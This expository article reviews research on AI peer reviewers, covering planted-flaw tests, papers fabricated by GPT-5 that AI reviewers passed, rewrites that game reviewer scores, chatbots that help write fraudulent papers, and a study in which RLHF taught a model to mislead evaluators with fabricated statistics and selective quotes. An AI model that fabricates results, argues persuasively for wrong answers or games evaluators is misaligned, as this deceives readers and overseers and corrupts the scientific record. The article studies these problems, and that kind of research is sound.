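The researchers had GPT-4o-mini extract each paper's research logic, break one link in it and edit the text to match. They used three kinds of edit, which the table illustrates with the yeast paper.

| Edit | Altered sentence | What a reviewer finds by tracing support |
|---|---|---|
| A finding outruns its conclusions | The protein makes this strain grow faster. | The conclusions establish a correlation and rule out the shelf. Neither rules out that fast growth raises the protein level. |
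| A conclusion gains an unsupported addition | Cultures with more of the protein grow faster, and the difference is even larger at 35 °C. | None of the results comes from cultures at 35 °C. |
| A result no longer fits | The quarter with the most protein doubled every 90 minutes, and the quarter with the least every 92. | Two minutes is hardly enough to support the first conclusion, and is hard to reconcile with a gap of 30 minutes on each shelf. |

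To alter findings, GPT-4o-mini turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a cause, or dropped a condition such as "at about 30 °C". In one original paper, a training method raised accuracy by 5 percent, and the altered version added "an even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment had produced. In another, GPT-4o-mini changed ChatGPT's consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which a reviewer who read only the abstract and conclusions could not notice.

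### Twelve reviewers and 931 altered papers

The test used 133 papers from major conferences on AI and language processing. GPT-4o-mini produced 391 versions with broken logic. Another 540 versions had harmless edits, such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, small language mistakes or a different layout.

Nine of the 12 reviewers used one of five general language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two versions of DeepSeek) with either a plain request for a review or a request that included the conference's guidelines. The other three were TreeReviewer, which breaks the task into a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, both trained on peer reviews.

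Dycke and Gurevych compared each reviewer's reports on the original and altered versions by the number of comments on research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A reviewer that noticed the flaws should on average comment more on the logic, make fewer positive statements, and give lower scores. The harmless edits show how much the reports change when no flaw is introduced.

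No reviewer responded significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any of the three outcomes. The nearest to an exception was a small DeepSeek model, whose share of positive statements differed at p = 0.068 after a correction for testing many reviewers. For the size of the effect, the researchers calculated

z = |average change after flaws − average change after harmless edits| / s,

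where s is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits, and averaged z over the three outcomes. The reviewers scored between 0.018 and 0.126. Because the formula ignores the direction of a change, even a reviewer completely indifferent to flaws would score about 0.05 by chance, on a rough calculation from the number of versions. The median of the 12 scores is 0.052.

To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, the researchers created an artificial one. It paraphrased a review of the original paper and, for the flawed versions, added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered the score. It reached a z of 1.702 and differed significantly on all three outcomes.

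That was an easy case because paraphrases of one review hardly vary, whereas the real reviewers were much less consistent. The researchers compared reports on the original and harmlessly edited versions of 48 papers. They measured overlap by dividing the number of points two reports shared by the total number of distinct points across the two. The average overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, depending on the reviewer. Two reports of ten points each would score 0.54 if they had seven in common. With so much variation, a reviewer would have to respond to flaws fairly often for the averages to show it.

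### A review can't mention everything

A fair objection to tests that only check whether a review mentions a particular planted error is that reviews weigh many things. If a paper has little new to offer, a reviewer may reasonably write about that and leave out an overstated finding.

The average-effect design was meant to address this problem. Both versions of a paper are equally novel and almost equally well written, so a reviewer's other concerns apply to both. Suppose a reviewer mentions the flaw in only 20 of 100 papers and lowers the score by one point each time. The average score still falls by 0.2 points. If scores varied after harmless edits with a standard deviation of one point, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.07 points by chance, given the number of versions in the study. A drop of 0.2 would usually be distinguishable from chance, but a drop of 0.1, from a reviewer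 that noticed half as many flaws, usually would not.

The study is good evidence that automated reviewers don't regularly notice and penalize broken logic, but it doesn't rule out that they do so in one paper out of ten. It also can't show whether the reviewers missed the flaws or dismissed them as trivial. The edits targeted each paper's most important finding. Three language researchers reviewed a sample of the edits, which were highlighted, and judged that 90.2 percent damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this was only 0.20, where 0 is chance. Nobody asked human reviewers to read the altered papers without the highlights, so we don't know how many flaws people would have caught.

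*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) directly counted how often automated reviewers mentioned the flaw in 115 of the same flawed papers. Three review systems built on the much larger model Qwen3.5-397B mentioned it in 15 to 21 percent of papers. A retrained version of CycleReviewer, the automated reviewer that could often tell AI papers from human ones, mentioned it in 2 percent.

The researchers' own system, ProReviewer, did best with 27 percent, although its model is about a fiftieth the size of Qwen3.5-397B. Somewhat like a person tracing support, it keeps a log that marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and uses the log to decide which section to read next. For example, if the introduction claims robustness across domains, ProReviewer can look up the experiments and record that they cover only one. It noticed 24 percent of the altered findings,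 while no other system noticed more than 12 percent.

ProReviewer had logged some of the flaws that its reviews left out, which partly supports the defence that reviewers notice more flaws than they report. But Fang and colleagues also found many cases where it had overlooked inconsistent numbers or a reversed direction of causation.

### Contradictions in 257 papers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on a more obvious flaw, a passage that contradicts the rest of the paper. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro map how the claims and evidence in 257 AI papers support each other. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at a time to contradict the original, producing 1,164 altered versions. For example, one paper shows that the image model CLIP can defend itself against attacks with its own encoder. In the altered version, one passage says that it can't, while the rest of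 the paper still argues that it can.

The table shows the share of contradictions that each system noticed, with OpenAI's o3 model as the judge.

| System and model | Contradictions of a main claim, % | All contradictions, % |
|---|---|---|
| AgentReview, GPT-4o | 15 | 6 |
| AI Reviewer, o4-mini | 11 | 7 |
| LLM-Review, GPT-4.1 | 15 | 6 |
| LLM-Review, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 16 |
| Multi-Layered Review, Claude Sonnet 4, one review | 61 | 28 |
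| Multi-Layered Review, Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | 73 | 41 |

Multi-Layered Review, Teo and colleagues' own system, outlines the paper, rereads it for evidence and gaps, and then writes a review. In the last row, a contradiction counts as noticed if any of the four reviews mentions it. All systems were worse at noticing contradictions of details, which a reviewer should give lower priority.

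Teo and colleagues attribute the improvement in LLM-Review to the change of model, but they also changed how much of each paper the system received. It cut papers off after 6,500 tokens with GPT-4.1 and received the full text with Claude, so the GPT-4.1 version may not have received some of the passages it needed.

The 73 percent figure is much higher than any result in the tests on Dycke and Gurevych's papers, probably in part because contradictions are easier to spot than overstatements. People who read 50 of the altered passages judged that 34 percent did not flow naturally, which could also have made some of the alterations easier to spot. Multi-Layered Review did worse on real errors. In a test on 211 withdrawn papers, many of them in mathematics, it raised a problem similar to the authors' stated reason for withdrawing them in 26 percent of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16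 percent.

### Whether general reasoning carries over

The models in these tests were much better at mathematics and programming than their reviews suggest. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, conclude that strong general reasoning does not carry over to scientific argument. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small Llama models on seven tasks, from finding claims in grant abstracts to writing replies to reviewers. The most striking result came from a task in which the models had to decide whether a sentence in an author's reply agreed with the reviewer, disputed the criticism or did neither. On this task, o3 was right only 49.5 percent of the time, and Gemini 32.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

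However, that task is about following a conversation and has little to do with checking support. In the task closest to tracing support, the models received a claim and relevant evidence and had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. Both o3 and Gemini were right about 86 percent of the time. For the writing tasks, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona scored answers by their similarity to human ones, so a good reply that made different points would have scored badly. They also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that outperformed o3 on the replies, perhaps partly because it had learned how the annotators applied their labels.

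The general conclusion therefore seems too strong. The results fit a narrower explanation, that models judge a link in an argument fairly well once someone points it out but often fail to find it themselves. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with fallacies, which it classified much better when given the missing premise.

### Results with newer models

The tests described so far used older models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 357 errors planted in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Of its four types of error, "general issues" is the closest to faulty research logic. It includes methods that don't match the results, evidence that the study never produced, and abstracts that contradict the body of the paper, but it also includes typos.

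Each model wrote one set of reviews when given a single sentence asking for a referee report, and another when given 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of general issues that the models detected.

| Model | Short request, astrophysics | Instructions, astrophysics | Short request, machine learning | Instructions, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 73 | 69 | 84 |
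| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 36 | 29 | 58 |

The best of these figures are much better than the 2025 results would have suggested, and they don't seem to come from systems complaining about everything. When the stronger systems reviewed unaltered copies, a panel of AI judges rejected only 3 percent of their comments on general issues as clearly false. An editor can't infer from this how many sound papers would get an unjustified complaint, because the 3 percent is a share of comments, not papers.

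Instructions mattered even more for Claude Code, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that could run programs. On the astrophysics papers, it detected 29 percent of all errors with the short request and 61 percent with the long instructions. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without running any checks. Instructions also helped weaker models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models detected 12.1 percent of planted errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2 percent with one that asked them to verify the paper. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any planted error that reversed a reported trend.

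This suggests that reviewers miss some flaws because they don't look for them. That can't be the whole explanation, since reviewers given the same short request differ by about 40 percentage points on general issues.

Automated reviewers still have difficulty noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One deleted passage included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and any data they had excluded. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many of them were justified.

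Tracing support doesn't catch every omission either. A reviewer would notice an unsupported conclusion if the yeast researchers removed the result for each shelf but still concluded that the warmer shelf doesn't matter. But if they removed every mention of the shelves, the remaining argument would look complete, and only a reviewer who thought to ask about temperature would notice the gap.

The newest models have reviewed real submissions, but not ones with planted flaws. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review submissions to the ICLR conference. Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 82 percent of its papers, while Opus 5.5 did so for only 12 percent of nearly the same papers. In a comparison of their critiques, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another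 model judged that the papers' text supported 83 percent of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and 87 percent of those Opus 4.6 listed. Opus 5.5 therefore raises many more points with similar accuracy, which ought to help it catch broken logic, though nobody has tested this directly.

If Dycke and Gurevych's comparison were repeated with these models, the reviewers' comments would be more informative than their scores. On a scale from 1 to 4, all but two of the 475 reviews in Guo's main sample gave a 2 or a 3, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2, so scores have little room to fall when a paper's logic is broken. Some reviewers also voice concerns about a paper and recommend accepting it anyway.

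An editor could ask an automated reviewer for the paper's chain of reasoning instead of a score. The reviewer would list each main finding, the conclusions and results that support it, and where they appear in the paper. A person could then check the most important links. This check would be necessary because, in an audit of ProReviewer, only 87.2 percent of the log entries cited in its reviews were faithful to the paper. Common mistakes were reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table and adding an explanation that was not in the paper.

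## Fabricated papers and the AI reviewers that accepted them

A reviewer can trace every finding back to its results and still accept a paper whose authors made the results up, because invented numbers can support a conclusion as neatly as real ones. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, measured how often AI reviewers do this. Their program wrote research papers without running a single experiment, and with the most successful strategy, 67 or 82 percent of them passed, depending on the cutoff. (The abstract that Jiang and colleagues have in the online proceedings of ACL, the 2026 conference that published the work, gives a maximum of 18 percent, but the results in the paper itself give 82.)

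### Papers without experiments

GPT-5 proposed 25 topics in AI research, such as how to train models with lower carbon emissions. For each topic, it invented results, made figures and tables from them, and wrote a complete paper. It repeated this four times per topic in each of six setups, producing about 100 papers per setup. Five of the setups each used a different strategy to make the papers seem convincing, and the sixth combined all five.

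Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. They were given only the paper and couldn't run code to check it. The program that wrote the papers had no information about the reviewers and couldn't revise a paper after a review. It also didn't hide instructions to AI reviewers in its papers, as some human authors have done.

To set a passing score, Jiang and colleagues had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The conference accepted about 32 percent of submissions that year, and a cutoff of 7 for the average score came closest to reproducing that rate. The researchers also used a lower cutoff of 6.67. They estimated that the conference had accepted at least half of the real papers scoring 6.67 or higher. Because each average combines three whole-number scores, the two cutoffs differ by one point from one reviewer.

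AI reviewers often give higher scores than human reviewers do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found average scores of 7.3 from a GPT reviewer and 6.1 from a Claude reviewer, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. With a fixed cutoff, a fabricated paper could pass just because nearly every paper does. *BadScientist* instead based its cutoff on the scores that the same models gave real submissions.

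### Five features a reviewer can look for

The table translates the five strategies into things a reviewer might notice in the yeast paper.

| Feature | In the yeast paper | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outsized gains | The protein speeds up growth five times as much as any earlier treatment. | Why did earlier studies find so much less? |
| Selective baselines | The paper compares its cultures with two slow strains and gives no measure of variation. | Which fast strains are missing, and how much do repeated runs differ? |
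| Statistical display | A supplement lists exact p-values and error bars for everything, and the data will be "available soon". | Can anyone recalculate the numbers now? |
| Polished consistency | Terms, captions and decimal places match throughout. | Nothing, since honest authors polish their papers too. |
| A proof with a hidden gap | A theorem about growth rates comes with a formal proof in which one step fails. | What does each step assume, and is that true here? |

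None of these features proves that a paper is fabricated. Some real discoveries produce large gains, and many honest authors take months to release the data they promised. Polish is the least useful sign, and a paper with flawless cross-references would also do well on the measures of scientific slop. The other features at least give the reviewer a question to ask, though the reviewer usually has to look outside the paper for the answer.

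### How often the papers passed

| Strategy | Passed at 7, % | Passed at 6.67, % | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsized gains | 67.0 | 82.0 | 39.5 |
| Selective baselines | 32.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Statistical display | 53.5 | 69.7 | 31.8 |
| Polished consistency | 44.0 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| All five | 52.0 | 69.0 | 51.7 |

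At the stricter cutoff, fabricated papers that claimed outsized gains passed about twice as often as real ICLR submissions. Fabricated papers with selective baselines passed about as often as real submissions, which is far too often for papers with no research behind them.

Outsized gains worked best of the five, though they ought to be the easiest to doubt. The AI reviewers apparently treated a huge improvement more as a merit than as a reason for suspicion. That isn't absurd, because such a paper would deserve a high score if its results were real. Human reviewers normally take the authors' word that the experiments happened, and the AI reviewers seem to have done the same.

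Combining all five strategies drew the most concerns and worked less well than outsized gains alone, perhaps because it gave reviewers more to object to. I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences in the table, because with about 100 papers on 25 topics in each setup, a gap of ten points could easily be chance.

The experiment also lacks a useful control, because every fabricated paper used at least one strategy. We don't know how often GPT-5's invented papers would have been accepted without any. Some may have been accepted simply because related models give high scores to GPT-5's writing style. All three reviewers were models from the same company as GPT-5, and GPT-5 also judged whether a review raised an integrity concern.

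### More reviewers, same mistake

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a panel of AI reviewers becomes more consistent as it grows. Suppose M independent reviewers score a paper on a scale from a to b, and each reviewer's score has a variance of σ². Suppose also that the average over endlessly many such reviews would be γ points from the cutoff. The probability that the panel's decision differs from the one this long-run average would give is at most

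exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

For example, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a variance of 1 and a long-run average one point from the cutoff, the bound on the error rate is 69 percent for three reviewers and 2 percent for 30. In simulations, the error rates were well below the bound.

However, an "error" here only means a decision that differs from what the reviewers would decide on average. If their average opinion of a fabricated paper is favourable, a larger panel is more likely to accept it. The proof also assumes that reviewers err independently, which is doubtful for AI models. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores.

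### Concerns that don't stop a paper

A reviewer of the invented yeast paper might write that a fivefold gain with no variation between runs is hard to believe, and then give the paper an 8. Jiang and colleagues call this concern-acceptance conflict. They measured it as the share of papers flagged by a model for integrity concerns that still received passing scores.

In three of the six setups, o4-mini gave passing scores to every paper it raised concerns about, but judging from the percentages, there were only about two, four and five such papers. The results for o3 are more reliable because it raised concerns about more papers, 26 to 51 percent in each setup. It passed 26 to 52 percent of those papers, depending on the setup, or roughly a third of about 180 overall.

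It would help to know how often o3 passed the papers it had no concerns about. If it passed two thirds of them, its concerns lowered its scores a good deal, though not enough. If it passed one third, the same share as for the papers it had concerns about, its concerns had no effect.

A reviewer who suspects fabrication but can't confirm it may reasonably score the paper as written and leave the suspicion for the editor to judge. This works if the editor reads the review, but the warning is lost if a system only averages the scores.

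Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that a paper with an integrity concern not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrules the concern. This rule would have helped only partly in their own experiment. At least one reviewer raised a concern about 39.5 percent of the fabricated papers with outsized gains. Even if all of those had been among the 67 percent that passed at the stricter cutoff, more than a quarter of these papers would still have been accepted. The rule could also delay many honest papers if reviewers often raise concerns about them.

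### Two attempted remedies

The researchers tried two ways of making the reviewers more suspicious, using 50 of the fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. In the first, each model wrote a normal review and also had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, quoting lines as evidence. In the second, it only checked for fabrication.

| Remedy | Model | Detection rate, % | False positive rate, % |
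|---|---|---|---|
| Review and check | o3 | 81.6 | 44.9 |
| Review and check | o4-mini | 0 | 8.0 |
| Review and check | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check only | o3 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Check only | o4-mini | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Check only | GPT-4.1 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

o3 achieved the best result, labelling 67 percent of the papers correctly when given the combined task. When asked only to check for fabrication, it flagged almost every paper. With both remedies, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones.

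Even o3's best result would be of little use to a conference. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag 41 of them along with 427 real papers, so 91 percent of the flags would be wrong. Jiang and colleagues say that flags should only prompt further checks and that authors should be able to appeal, but checking 468 papers would be a lot of work.

With the combined task, the share of papers about which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share that passed at the stricter cutoff also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. Jiang and colleagues see this as more evidence that concerns hardly affect scores. They may be right, but the pass rates seem to cover the real and fabricated papers together. If most of the additional passes went to real papers, the reviewers' decisions improved.

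A specialised detector may do better than a reviewer with an extra instruction. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a classifier to recognise fabricated papers from their tables of results. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers similar to its training data and 0.883 on others. The drop matters because people who fabricate papers will not keep using the generators that produced the training data.

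### Would people have noticed?

Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out human reviewers, so their results can't show that people would have done better. A human reviewer with the same paper and no data would also have had to decide whether to believe the numbers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that human reviewers are harder to impress than AI reviewers. In *MLReplicate* (2026), a test of six automated research systems, an automated review accepted ten of the systems' papers. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing published claims, reports that 59 percent of the human reviews of those ten papers reported fabricated or unsupported claims. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which AI reviewers gave a set of generated papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. But neither example involved a system designed to deceive, and in the first, 41 percent of the human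 reviews reported no such claims even though the papers were machine-written.

The best recent evidence in favour of AI reviewers measures preference for their reviews over human ones, not their ability to detect fabricated papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors who judged ten of the pairs preferred it 87 percent of the time.

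That result is impressive, even with so few pairs for the editors. But the papers were drafts that university researchers had submitted for advice, and the comparison measured the quality of that advice. An author who wants to improve a paper has no reason to deceive the reviewer. A model could give such authors the best advice available and still accept invented data.

### Newer reviewers

The three reviewers in *BadScientist* are now old models. Newer models find more errors and often give lower scores, but lower scores alone wouldn't change the pass rates, because the cutoff depends on how the same reviewer scores real papers. If a stricter model takes two points off every paper, the cutoff also falls by two points. Fabricated papers would pass less often only if the newer model ranked them lower relative to real ones.

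*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with newer models, although it used real papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in 12 ways. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation in one direction, for example by putting either more or less emphasis on comparisons with other methods. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the rewrites.

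| What the rewrite changed | Average change in score, stronger version | Average change in score, weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence of claims, including novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Emphasising favourable comparisons affected scores the most, and fancier language had almost no effect. This fits *BadScientist*, where fabricated papers that claimed outsized gains did well, though the effects here are much smaller than its pass rates might suggest. The reviewers also differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, lowered its scores for the weaker versions much more than GPT-5.5 did, and some reviewers scored certain "stronger" versions below the originals.

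Telling the models to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to presentation. This fits the concern about cutoffs, since a strict reviewer can give every paper a lower score and still prefer the one that presents its results most favorably.

The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, which is one reason for caution. They had instructions to preserve the science, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and code. Some papers may also have become clearer, and reviewers should reward that.

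Authors can get larger effects by aiming for a high score rather than a particular style. Gal (2026), *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the papers' abstracts. The strongest method raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini. Soundness scores also rose, although the research was the same. The method took about five minutes and one dollar per paper.

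Baumann and colleagues used a simpler method, giving a model the paper and its AI review and asking for a rewrite, and still raised scores by 0.45 points on average. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (July 2026) brought the problem to a wider audience. Its headline is fair as far as scores are concerned, but these tests measured only whether rewriting could raise a real paper's score. Raising that score by a point is easier than getting a newer model to accept experiments that never happened.

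### The contest between AI papers and AI reviewers

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and official records, most available by July 2026. It describes a sequence in which AI makes papers easier to produce, journals and conferences use AI to keep up, and authors learn what the AI reviewers reward. Conferences then introduce safeguards, and some authors look for ways around them.

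The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones. For example, the AAAI-26 conference produced an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. Good experimental evidence also shows that presentation affects AI reviewers. In one study that the survey covers, Yang and colleagues kept the evidence in each paper fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to AI reviews. This raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and some criticisms disappeared even though the limitations they described remained.

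Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed the decisions of real conferences. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 gave no score or recommendation to accept or reject, and human reviewers assessed the same papers, so a fabricated paper that fooled the AI would still have had to get past the humans. The situation Jiang and colleagues warn about, where AI writes the papers and AI alone decides which ones to accept, is a worst case, and major conferences do not work that way today.

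The survey treats *BadScientist* separately from experiments on presentation because its papers contain no real evidence, and I think this distinction is right. If a reviewer overrates a real study because of confident wording, someone can correct the judgment by reading the paper more carefully, but careful reading may not help when the data are invented. The reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested were not good at noticing broken research logic, but even that skill might not have exposed the invented data.

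Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors of AI-generated research were right 55 percent of the time with the paper alone and 82 percent of the time when they also had the code, logs and records of what the programs did. The reviewers in *BadScientist* had none of these. A dishonest author could fabricate logs too, but would have to keep them consistent with the paper and with code that others can run.

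### How readily chatbots help

Fabricating a paper with AI also requires a model that will write one. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (March 2026) describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, designed most of the test and ran it.

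The requests fell into five classes, from naive curiosity to open fraud. At the harmless end, a user had ideas about gravity and wanted to know where to post them. At the fraudulent end, a user wanted to damage a competitor by submitting bad papers in that person's name. Another user asked for a machine learning paper with made-up results, and in one instance Grok-4 supplied one, including the fake data.

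GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. In longer exchanges, where the user kept replying with things like "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some requests. Claude models resisted best, and Grok models and early versions of GPT did worst.

"Helped" here includes giving information that a user could apply to the task later. Anthropic used a stricter criterion in its own tests, counting only content that someone could use fraudulently. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 1 percent of the time and Grok-3 more than 30 percent. Both comparisons favour Claude and have links to Anthropic, so an independent test would be welcome, but the difference in Anthropic's tests is large.

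A refusal in a chat also doesn't show what a model will do as part of a larger program. GPT-5 complied with none of Alemi and Ginsparg's requests when asked only once, but it wrote all the fabricated papers in *BadScientist*.

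## Wrong answers that convince readers

Jiang and colleagues designed their paper generator to deceive. A model might also learn to mislead readers without anyone intending it, if its training rewards answers for seeming right.

### Training on human approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

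The developers want correct answers, but the ratings only record which answers people approved of. Suppose c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and w is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × w.

If a chatbot is right half the time, and raters approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 45 percent of its wrong ones, they approve 67.5 percent of its answers overall. If it learns to argue for its wrong answers so well that raters approve 70 percent of them, overall approval rises to 80 percent with no gain in accuracy. To get the same increase from accuracy alone, it would have to be right about 78 percent of the time. On hard questions, learning to argue more persuasively may be much easier than learning to give better answers.

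In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs that each model had produced before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

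The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could consult a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training, % | Wrong outputs accepted after training, % |
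|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests per problem | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. (Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. For a check meant to flag errors, this is the share of errors it misses.) In the first case, evaluators gave the wrong verdict 58.5 percent of the time after the training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they weren't making less effort.

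### What changed in the arguments

The question-answering model made up evidence even before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, the model supported a wrong answer with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The model also quoted selectively from the passage, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked up the quotation.

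The arguments became more consistent, too. The earlier model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and evaluators noticed. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. Wen and colleagues give examples of these features but don't count them, so we don't know how much each one helped convince evaluators.

The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, but they were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

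Consistency is one of the first things a careful reader checks. Training made the model more consistent without changing its accuracy, so readers who relied on consistency would have trusted the trained model more for no good reason.

### A setup that couldn't reward the truth

However, the experiment has a serious flaw. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the training program cut off each passage at about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was too short to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

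They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original drop in accuracy therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

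Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said many training programs cut off long inputs, and they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long text. But their paper had mentioned neither choice and had presented the training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues seem right that this experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They don't dispute the general risk, and say that optimizing for users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. They tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained model still stands.

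The reward model scored arguments about a text it had never read. This flaw is almost useful for studying how readers judge arguments, because someone who doesn't know physics judges a physics paper in much the same way. Training against this reward model made the arguments more consistent and the evidence more convincing, but the answers were no more likely to be right.

### Arguing with newer models

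*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with newer models, three using GPT-4.5 and one using GPT-5. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, then discussed five of these with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up, so the experiments measure how well people resist convincing errors, not how often chatbots make them.

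The last conversation in the third experiment was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants switched to it.

| | Advisor right in the first four conversations, % | Advisor wrong in the first four conversations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67 | 21 |
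| Participants got no feedback | 38 | 48 |

Without feedback, people trusted an advisor that had always been wrong at least as much as one that had always been right (48 versus 38 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). The conversation itself mattered, because a one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded only 17 percent of participants overall, while conversations persuaded 42 percent.

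The models' arguments for right answers contained more mathematics and more appeals to general principles such as physical laws. Their arguments for wrong answers more often began by acknowledging the other person's point. These features differ between right and wrong answers by the same model, unlike the order of moves in an introduction. But they are only tendencies, so a reader can't tell much from them in a single argument.

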